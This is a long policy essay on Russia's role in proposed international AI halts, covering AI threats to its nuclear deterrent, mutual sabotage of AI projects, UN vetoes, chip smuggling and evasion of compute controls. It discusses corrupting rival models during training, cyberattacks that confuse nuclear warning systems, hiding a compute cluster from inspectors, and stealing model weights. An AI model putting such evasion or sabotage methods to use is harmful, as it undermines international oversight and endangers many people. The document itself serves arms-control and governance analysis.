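Even excellent missile defences would not stop every way of delivering a bomb. James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote the RAND collection's chapter on nuclear weapons, thinks a threatened state could smuggle small devices into its rival's cities or hide them on the seabed. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo, partly in response to American missile defence. These weapons would help preserve deterrence, but a world in which nuclear powers hid bombs in each other's ports would be very dangerous.

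### Breaking into command systems

An attacker might also try to stop Russia from giving the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, and the hardest to assess from outside. AI systems are already good at finding flaws in software. Pimpale doubts that they could take over a warning system, but thinks they could delay or confuse it, or make its operators distrust what they saw. A ten-minute delay could give the attacker enough time to destroy Russia's silo missiles before they were launched.

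Nuclear powers can defend against this by disconnecting important computers from outside networks, using separate systems with different software, and keeping codes on paper. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. An intruder would probably need access for a long time before the attack, and if Russia discovered the intrusion, it might conclude that an attack was coming. The attacker also could not test its methods on the real network.

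Perimeter is another obstacle. Winter-Levy describes it as a system built to retaliate automatically if it determined that the leadership had been destroyed. The Modern War Institute at West Point calls it semi-automated and says it passes launch authority to lower levels. On either account, Russia might still launch its missiles if Putin were killed or isolated. Because a cyberattack would probably disable command only temporarily, the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before Russia restored control.

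### How certain an attacker would have to be

Most of the disagreement is about how much certainty an attacker would need. Suppose AI gave the United States a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of Russia's 198 mobile launchers, and each attempt succeeded or failed independently. On average two launchers would survive, with perhaps six warheads between them. The chance that none survived would be 0.99^198, or about 14 per cent. At 99.9 per cent for each launcher, it would be about 82 per cent. Real failures would not be independent, since a decoy that fooled the system once might fool it many times. This makes both complete success and disastrous failure more likely than they would be if the attempts were independent.

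Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably estimate such an attack's chances of success, because no one could test it in advance and thousands of steps would have to work on the first attempt. He also cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining the sensor data may be computationally intractable, so that no computer could do it in time. But many problems that are intractable in the worst case have approximate solutions that work well in practice, and an attacker might accept an approximation.

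How much of Russia's arsenal a strike would have to destroy to be worthwhile is partly a political judgment. Many academic strategists think that destroying 90 per cent of it would be useless, because losing even a few cities would make victory meaningless. American policy has long been that limiting the damage is worthwhile, because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Moscow has to plan for an American president who takes this view.

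Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect superintelligence to produce "superweapons" that could undermine deterrence in ways nobody can now foresee. Fearon objects that if one may imagine any capability that physics allows, no defence is possible and debate becomes pointless. That is a fair criticism of the method, but it does not show that the danger is small. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could manipulate a country's leaders or the people who run its command system.

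The speed of AI progress may matter more than the final level of capability. Satellites, undersea sensors and interceptors take years to build, and Russia would see them being built. Better software for analysing existing satellite images could be ready within months, with no visible sign. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very rapid advance could leave one side's weapons exposed until it adapted. Armed forces are slow to adopt new technology, which would shorten this period of exposure, but a lagging state might also be slow to notice that it had begun.

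On this evidence, a fully successful strike against Russia looks very unlikely in the next few years. That judgment is much less secure for the mid-2030s, because it assumes that countermeasures will keep up with research that AI may greatly accelerate. Russia's leaders might also come to fear such a strike long before one could succeed. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, even if they are wrong. American officials and executives who promise decisive military superiority through AI could therefore frighten Russia even if no such capability is built.

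### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A frightened state could try to stop its rivals' AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states will sabotage anyone who bids for AI dominance, and that this threat will lead all sides to hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could begin with covert interference, such as corrupting a model during training. If that failed, the saboteur could move to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres.

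Russia seems at first to suit this role. It has the spies, hackers and missiles that sabotage requires, and sabotage does not obviously require frontier AI. Katzke and Futerman think a state is less likely to attack a rival's project if it believes it can win the race itself. China can believe that and Russia can't, so by this reasoning Russia has more motive to attack. They add that a threatened state might gamble on a limited strike, hoping the United States would not answer with full nuclear retaliation.

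Russia would first have to know when to act. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that mutual sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that chips and data centres, which rivals can observe most easily, may not reveal how far a project has got. This would be an even bigger problem for Russia because it has few people who have trained a large model and could interpret what its spies found.

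Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, everyone can see where it came from, and retaliation is almost certain to do terrible damage. AI, by contrast, advances in small steps, so it is unclear which step should trigger an attack. Sabotage may also fail, or only delay the work while its owner moves it elsewhere.

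A commenter on their essay suggests a clearer limit: thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. The commenter expects this to take months to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. But according to *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026), leading technologists warned in July 2026 that they might be close to automating AI research. If they are, Moscow may have little time to announce such a limit and persuade others that it is serious.

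Sabotage might also fail when Russia most needed it, because a state with the best AI could use it to protect its networks and search for spies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Russia could destroy an American data centre with a missile, but that would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. Wildeford and Delaney point out that America's 2018 nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response even to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

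Russia would face two further difficulties that a close competitor would not. If it sabotaged only American projects, China might become dominant instead, and Russia could hardly bomb China, which supplies its chips and buys its oil. A delay would also help Russia less than China, which could use an extra year to catch up with the United States, while Russia would still be behind both. Stealing a model would narrow the gap, though Russia would have far fewer chips to run it on.

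Russia could therefore be a dangerous saboteur without reliably contributing to mutual deterrence. It could make a bid for dominance riskier and more expensive, especially through early covert attacks, but it probably could not stop two determined frontrunners for long. If Moscow understands this, it has a reason to prefer an agreement while its threats can still influence other states.

### What Moscow means by deterrence

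Russian ideas about deterrence would make such threats harder to interpret. The Russian word usually translated as deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". Zatsepina (2025) explains in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that Western deterrence relies mainly on the threat of a response, while Russian strategic deterrence also includes acting in advance, in both peacetime and war, with tools ranging from diplomacy and information campaigns to conventional and nuclear weapons.

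Moscow could therefore see a cyberattack on an American AI laboratory as ordinary deterrence, while Washington could see it as the start of a war. Russian policy documents also widen the range of dangers that might justify a nuclear response. The 2020 document reserves the right to respond to non-nuclear threats that endanger the state's survival. The 2024 version says an adversary should remain uncertain about the "scale, time and place" of retaliation.

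MAIM depends on clear limits, because a state can avoid crossing a limit only if it knows where the limit is. Moscow, which usually keeps its limits vague, could state plainly which AI projects it would not accept. It would then lose some of the ambiguity it values, and would risk looking weak if someone crossed the limit and it did not respond.

Zatsepina also discusses "reflexive control", the Russian practice of shaping what an opponent perceives so that the opponent chooses what Russia wants. A government that thinks this way might exaggerate its fear of American AI to win concessions. It might also suspect that American claims about superintelligence were a trick to make Russia waste money. Her study analyses doctrine and speeches, so it cannot show how Russian commanders would behave in a crisis. But it suggests that Western negotiators should ask Moscow what it would treat as an attack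 rather than assume they know.

### What fear would do to Moscow's choice

Russia has a stronger reason to support a general halt if it fears for its deterrent, because that fear raises the security gain in the earlier inequality. A halt would do most to slow the advances that are hardest to predict, such as automated weapons research and new methods of cyberattack. It would be worth less to Moscow if Moscow accepted Fearon's argument.

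However, a halt on the terms of the MIRI draft would not remove the danger. A program that recognises missile launchers in radar images can be small enough to fall far below the draft's limits on training runs. Existing general models could also still be used to look for weaknesses in Russian networks. Russia would therefore still want the nuclear assurances discussed earlier, perhaps in a separate treaty that also covered surveillance satellites and undersea drones. Pimpale argues that the leading state has no incentive to join such a treaty when only the lagging state would benefit. Russia would have to offer something in return, perhaps cuts in its own arsenal or limits on Poseidon.

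A holders' agreement would leave Russia more exposed. Netting and decoys would still work, but Russia would find it harder to tell whether they did, because it would have no AI comparable to the systems searching for its launchers. A council seat would help only if it gave Moscow real information about the holders' military work or a veto over it, and the holders would be reluctant to grant either.

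If Russia could get neither a halt nor a useful seat, it might try to protect its deterrent by changing how it controls its nuclear weapons. It could launch on the first warning of an attack, give lower-ranking officers authority to fire, or rely more on machines to interpret warnings and transmit orders. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about technological progress affect the risks states will take with AI in their nuclear systems. A state that expects to lose its deterrent may accept automation it would otherwise consider reckless.

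According to the Modern War Institute, Russia is the only nuclear power that has shown a willingness to deploy a fully autonomous nuclear-armed system, Poseidon. Experts at a Russian defence ministry research centre wrote in 2021 that AI should help analyse the situation when leaders consider using nuclear weapons, but that officials should make the final decision. An official with only a few minutes to decide may still accept the AI's analysis without question, and a false alarm could then start an unintended war.

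This gives the United States and China their own reason to care about Russia's fears, since they would be the likely targets of a mistaken launch. They could ask Moscow to keep humans in control of launch decisions, but Kimball points out that nuclear powers have no agreed definition of human control. To be useful in Russia's case, a definition would have to make clear whether Perimeter meets it. Moscow will be reluctant to explain or weaken that system while it thinks another country's AI might one day destroy its leadership before anyone could give an order.

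## Whether an agreement can work without Russia

If Russia refused every offer, the United States and China could still stop their own work on frontier AI, since they don't need Russia's chips, models or signature to do so. But a general halt would protect them only while nobody outside it kept developing frontier AI, so they would also have to prevent Russia from building it.

### Why the founders might ignore Moscow

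A few owners hold most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, found that in May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15 per cent. It also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of all AI compute by the end of that year. Inspectors could cover most frontier compute by visiting these five American companies and the largest Chinese ones.

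Manufacturing is even more concentrated. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI (2026), an AI institute at Stanford University. China is building an alternative, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could be around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. If China joined the agreement, Russia would have no large supplier of AI chips left.

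This concentration supports the prediction by Scher and colleagues that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in other developers or suppress them. They assume the coalition would be very worried about superintelligence, and they think it would have to enforce the limits everywhere. If the United States paused alone, they expect a Chinese company to catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but left everyone else free, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. On this view, the founders don't need Russia's consent, but they would have to prevent it from building frontier AI.

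The NPT is a partly encouraging precedent. It took effect in 1970 and lasted, although France and China did not join until 1992. However, both already had nuclear weapons, which the treaty would have let them keep. India and Pakistan also stayed out, and they went on to build the weapons that the treaty was meant to stop them from getting. Russia outside an AI agreement would be more like India and Pakistan, because it does not have frontier AI.

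### What a veto can stop

The founders could make the treaty without Russia's consent, but Russia could veto UN sanctions and a UN mandate to use force. The disputes over North Korea and Iran show how much such vetoes would matter.

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel of Experts, which had monitored UN sanctions on North Korea since 2009. Thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. Russia's delegate said the sanctions had failed and hurt ordinary North Koreans, and that the panel had become a Western weapon. The American delegate said the real reason was that the panel had begun reporting on Russia's own violations. South Korea's delegate compared the veto to destroying a security camera to escape detection.

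The veto ended the monitoring but not the sanctions, because repealing them would have required another resolution, which the United States could have vetoed. The American think tank CSIS points out in *Russia's Veto* (2024) that Russia had earlier supported those sanctions. If an AI agreement relied on UN inspectors whose mandate expired every year, Russia could end their work by vetoing the renewal. The agreement's founders could avoid this by employing the inspectors themselves.

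In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the UN panel's work. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) describes the team as a voluntary group. Unlike the UN panel, it has no Russian or Chinese experts. It can therefore publish findings that Moscow dislikes, though governments that distrust Washington may give them less weight.

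The veto has not stopped governments from monitoring North Korea or imposing their own sanctions on it. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that 15,000 to 30,000 North Koreans were working in Russia at the end of 2025, some of them building military drones. Russia disguised workers as students by giving them student visas. In October 2026, MSMT's participating governments welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

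It was harder to make other governments comply. North Korea's banned coal exports recovered after UN monitoring lapsed, using a shipping network that runs through China and Russia, according to a rights group cited in AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). The veto only partly explains the weak enforcement. The Council had told countries to send North Korean workers home by 2019, and many ignored the deadline while the panel was still operating. MSMT estimates that China hosts 20,000 to 70,000 of these workers, more than any other country. An AI agreement could avoid one weakness of the North Korea sanctions if China helped found it and enforced it seriously.

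The 2015 Iran nuclear deal shows one way to prevent a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. Under the Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal, if a participant reported a serious breach, the Council had to vote within 30 days on whether to continue sanctions relief. Unless it adopted a resolution to do so, the old sanctions returned automatically (UN News, 2025). Russia could not use its veto to stop this, because vetoing that resolution would end the relief.

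Britain, France and Germany triggered this "snapback" in August 2025. According to the United Nations, four members, including Russia and China, voted on 19 September to continue the sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained. The sanctions returned on 27 September. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* calls the mechanism unique and says nobody could block it.

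Russia denied that the sanctions had returned. When a reporter asked whether Moscow would enforce them, its UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said it did not recognise them, according to Reuters (2025). In June 2026 Russia and China tried to stop the Security Council from discussing the committee that oversees the sanctions. They lost by 11 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, and could not block the discussion because vetoes do not apply to procedural votes. But the committee's regular report was still held up, and the American delegate blamed the two countries, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

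The founders of an AI agreement could ask the Council for a similar arrangement, with sanctions that would take effect automatically if a state broke the limits. Russia would have to allow the resolution once, and would be more likely to do so before anyone had broken a rule. Even then, the founders could not rely on Russia to apply the sanctions, especially if Russia was the state that had broken the limits.

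### Conferences that need everyone

A consensus rule gives Russia more ways to obstruct an agreement, because it can block an entire text by objecting to one sentence. Russia blocked the final document of the NPT review conference in August 2022, after delegates from 151 states had spent four weeks on its 35 pages. In the final hours, Russia demanded changes to several paragraphs, including one that stressed the importance of Ukrainian control over the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces had seized. Hernández and Kimball (2022), in *Russia Blocks NPT Conference Consensus Over Ukraine*, report that Russia alone opposed the compromise text. Mukhatzhanova (2022), in *10th NPT Review Conference*, confirms that every other party was ready to accept it, although many found it weak.

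The blocked text included a pledge by Russia and the United States to negotiate a successor to New START before it expired in 2026. Russia gave up this commitment, which concerned its main nuclear relationship, to avoid a sentence about a power plant. The founders of an AI agreement could not assume that Russia would allow a text just because most of it suited its interests.

The 2026 conference also failed, but the main dispute was between the United States and Iran. Delegates could not agree on a paragraph in the fourth draft saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States had insisted on mentioning Iran's programme, according to Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). The conference's president then sought agreement on a smaller decision about how the review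 process should work. Russia, China and Iran blocked that decision, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

Negotiators had already weakened the text before the conference failed. An early draft called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the fourth draft did not, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). When every country must agree, negotiators can drop a useful sentence without any country having to block the whole document in public. But even after three failed conferences in a row, the NPT and all its obligations remained in force.

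Governments can also act together outside a forum that requires consensus. Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on which weapons and sensitive technologies should need an export licence. Russia has vetoed several additions to the group's list, so a growing number of members have adopted the blocked controls in their own laws, according to *Dual-use and arms trade controls* by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* counts eleven countries that have adopted or announced controls matching American ones. In November 2025 the European Union published a control list that included items on which the export-control groups had not reached unanimous agreement, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*.

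The Wassenaar case is a better precedent for chip controls than the NPT conferences, because the countries involved make or sell the technology and Russia mostly buys it. But these countries already cooperated closely, and China does not belong to the Wassenaar group. An AI coalition would have to agree on its controls with China, which is itself a target of many Western controls.

The founders could include Russia without giving it a veto. An earlier proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the five permanent members of the Security Council seats on a 15-member council. The council would approve inspections and most other decisions by majority vote. Russia would need at least seven allies to defeat a proposal that all fifteen members voted on. The United States and China would have no veto either,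 which may be why the later MIRI draft omits this arrangement.

### Staying outside

Russia could do more damage by staying outside a halt than by obstructing meetings. Under the MIRI draft, a member must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's request, but Russia would have no such duty if it didn't join. The coalition would have to rely on satellites, spies, records of chip sales and informants. The draft offers asylum to informants, who could include engineers at a secret Russian data centre.

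A hidden Russian project is more worrying because Russia could also host other countries' work. *Russia turning Siberia into an AI computing hub* (Aris, 2026) reports that Russia is already expanding data centres in Siberia, where electricity is cheap and the cold reduces cooling costs, and that China has signed up as a customer. Under a halt, a foreign company might use such a site to train a model that its own government had banned. The coalition could make its members responsible for what their companies do abroad. China would then have to stop Chinese firms from renting Russian computers for forbidden work, which it could do without Russia's permission.

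People would be harder to control than companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, and that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. A halt would leave many of these researchers without their usual work. Russia might need to hire only a few dozen, and some Russians who had emigrated might return if they were paid enough.

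Scher and colleagues suggest tracking where AI researchers work, and they point to the International Science and Technology Center, which grew out of American efforts to secure Soviet weapons. Founded in 1994, it gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their knowledge. Paying AI researchers to work on safety or medicine would cost little compared with building data centres. Most would probably prefer that to moving to Russia while it is at war, but the coalition could not count on all of them to accept.

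### Smuggled chips and stolen models

Export controls have failed to prevent large-scale chip smuggling. Smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimate, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Russia has smuggled in only thousands of chips and remains a "bit player" in AI, according to Miller's *In the global AI boom, Russia is conspicuously absent*. Since determined buyers have found ways around the controls, the difference suggests that Russia has few chips partly because it lacks buyers with money.

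Smuggling should be harder under a halt, because inspectors would know where most chips were and China would have a reason to stop the trade through Hong Kong. The most dangerous period would be just before members counted their chips. The earlier treaty draft gives members 120 days to find and declare their large clusters. Owners who expected strict limits might sell their chips quickly and cheaply, and Russia could buy them through middlemen. The founders could reduce this risk by freezing exports before announcing the agreement.

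Russia could steal a model instead of training one. A model the size of GigaChat 4, which has 708 billion parameters, takes up about 700 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it fits on a portable drive. The coalition could keep fewer copies and guard them better, but it could not recover a stolen file.

Under a general halt, Russia could steal at most what the leaders had when they stopped, whereas under a holders' agreement the holders would keep producing better models and Russia could keep stealing them.

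### Force against a nuclear power

The MIRI draft cites Iraq and Iran as precedents for using force, but neither had nuclear weapons. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. North Korea, which left the NPT and tested its first bomb in 2006, has faced heavy sanctions but no comparable attack. Its artillery could hit Seoul before it had a bomb, so nuclear weapons may be only part of the reason it hasn't been attacked.

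A simple calculation shows why Russia would be so much harder to threaten. Suppose a strike on a Russian data centre would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by r, but carried a chance q of starting a nuclear war. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of C and the war a loss of N, the strike makes sense only if

r·C > q·N

Scher and colleagues compare the danger of a single superintelligence built outside the agreement to that of a mass nuclear exchange. If the two losses are equal, a strike is justified only if it reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than it raises the chance of nuclear war. A strike that removed a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe but created a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war would fail this test. The same strike against a state without nuclear weapons would pass, because the risk of nuclear war would be close to zero.

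The strike would pass the test, however, if an AI catastrophe would be much worse than a nuclear war. C might be ten times N, for example, if superintelligence would kill everyone and a nuclear war would not. A president who believed this might attack, and Moscow could not rule out that he believed it. The threat would therefore be somewhat credible, but the president would have to be confident of the danger, which is difficult when few people know what is happening inside the data centre.

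Nuclear weapons do not protect Russia from every attack. Ukraine struck Russian nuclear bombers in 2025 without provoking nuclear retaliation. The coalition might reasonably conclude that it could covertly damage a Russian data centre, especially if it could deny responsibility. But an open American or Chinese attack would challenge Russia more directly than anything Ukraine can do. China, which shares a long border with Russia, would also be reluctant to join an open attack.

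### Twenty thousand chips outside a halt

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to a general halt, and Russia stays outside it and gathers 20,000 H100s. That is about 0.1 per cent of the world's AI compute, which Stanford HAI puts at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. At 2025 prices the chips alone would cost about $600 million, or $1.2 billion if middlemen doubled the price. Russia could afford that, but at its recent rate of smuggling it would need decades to get 20,000 chips, so it would need a new supplier or a rush of sales before the halt.

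At 40 per cent of their peak speed, these chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, in about 35 hours. In a year they could perform 2.5 × 10^26 operations, 250 times the limit.

The coalition would first have to detect the project. With cooling, the chips would use about 28 megawatts, roughly 2 per cent of the capacity of Russia's existing data centres, so their power use would not stand out. Shipments would be easier to spot. If Russia brought in the chips in 20 shipments and the coalition had a 10 per cent chance of detecting each one, it would have an 88 per cent chance of detecting at least one. But on average it would detect only two, so it would probably learn that the project existed without knowing its size, and it might conclude that Russia had only 2,000 chips.

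The coalition would not have to prove what the chips were for, because the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. It also bars non-members from owning large clusters at all. Russia could still say the chips were for weather forecasting, and some governments would believe it.

Next, the coalition would cut off supplies. TSMC would sell nothing to Russia, Nvidia would refuse it software and support, and China would close down the middlemen. This would be fairly effective at stopping Russia from getting another 20,000 chips. It would also make repairs difficult, so the cluster would slowly shrink. But Russia would keep the chips it already had, and those could run for years.

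China would then have to persuade Russia to give them up or admit inspectors. China would have more reason to press hard than if it only wanted Russia's signature, because a Russian project would threaten China too. It could cancel computing contracts in Siberia, hold back electronics or buy less oil. Under a general halt, it would have no new AI models to withhold.

Russia might well give way at this point, particularly if China offered it something in return. It might also declare 5,000 chips, invite inspectors to see them and hide the rest. A coalition that had detected only two shipments would have trouble exposing the lie. China might accept the offer to end its quarrel with Russia, while the United States might refuse it. The coalition is most likely to split at this stage, and pressure on Russia would be much weaker without China.

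If pressure failed, the United States and China could ask the Security Council for binding sanctions. Russia would veto them, even if all 14 other members voted for them. The coalition then could not oblige countries such as India and Turkey to stop trading with Russia. It could still apply its own sanctions and threaten foreign companies that helped the project, as Washington already does. The General Assembly would discuss the veto, as it did after the vote on North Korea, which would embarrass Moscow but would not change its access to chips. The veto would do limited harm because the most important suppliers would already be following the coalition's rules.

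That would leave force. The coalition could probably delay the project by covert sabotage, but it could not confidently destroy 20,000 chips on the territory of a nuclear power when it only partly knew where they were. The view that Russia's consent is unnecessary fails here, because Russia could keep the chips if it was determined to.

The founders could also try to buy the chips. Even at $1.2 billion, this would cost less than 0.2 per cent of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026, and far less than a war. But Russia would have to agree to sell, so the founders would again be bargaining over a price. A purchase would also encourage Russia, or someone else, to collect more chips to sell.

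### Better algorithms and home-made chips

Failure at the last step matters only if Russia can do something dangerous with the chips it keeps. Suppose the leaders' last model before the halt took four months to train on a campus the size of xAI's outside Memphis, which could power about 900,000 H100s. Training it would have taken about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP. The table shows how long Russia would need to match that model. A run that starts later needs less computation if algorithms have improved, so the calculation assumes that Russia picks the start date that lets it finish soonest and then trains without stopping.

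| Russia's chips | Algorithms do not improve | Computation needed falls 1.5-fold a year | Computation needed falls threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 148 years | 13 years | 5.5 years |
| 20,000 | 15 years | 7 years | 3.5 years |
| 100,000 | 3 years | 3 years | 2 years |

If algorithms did not improve, chip controls would work very well. Keeping Russia to 20,000 chips would hold it back for 15 years, and the coalition could tolerate a Russian project that it could not bomb. If algorithms improved at the threefold annual rate that Scher and colleagues cite, even cutting Russia's supply from 20,000 chips to 2,000 would gain only two years. After about six and a half years at that rate, 16 chips, few enough to stay undeclared under the MIRI draft, could do what 20,000 could do at the start.

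The threefold rate is probably too high for Russia working alone. It reflects the work of thousands of researchers at well-funded companies, most of whom would have stopped. Russia's few experts would also have to test their ideas on the same chips they needed for training. But progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. The coalition might have little warning of a similar discovery in Russia.

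AI could also make up for Russia's shortage of researchers. 20,000 H100s could run about 1,250 copies of a model the size of GigaChat 4, at 16 H100s per copy. If downloaded or stolen models could do useful AI research, Russia might improve its algorithms much faster than its few experts could. The coalition would then have much less time than shown in the middle column of the table.

The halt could also collapse before Russia caught up. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Washington or Beijing might restart because intelligence reports exaggerated Russia's progress. The possibility of a restart gives Moscow some reason for restraint. If work resumed, a single American campus would have 45 times as much computing power as the Russian project, and Russia's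 nuclear deterrent would lose the protection of the halt. The threat to resume is more believable than the threat to bomb Russia, but carrying it out would end the halt.

If Russia made its own chips, cutting off supplies would no longer stop it from adding to its cluster, and China would have less leverage. Russia is far from being able to do this. It hopes to make 28-nanometre chips by 2030. Nvidia's M40, a 28-nanometre chip from 2015, performed about 7 × 10^12 operations per second and used 250 watts. Matching 20,000 H100s would take about 2.8 million M40s and 700 megawatts, roughly half the capacity of all Russia's data centres. A newer design made for AI would need fewer chips, perhaps several times fewer, but the project would still be large enough to detect.

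A factory that made better chips would be hard to hide and would need foreign equipment for years. The main exception would be a factory with Chinese equipment and engineers. If China stopped enforcing the agreement, Russia could get chips without making them, and the coalition would lose its control over supplies and its best means of pressure.
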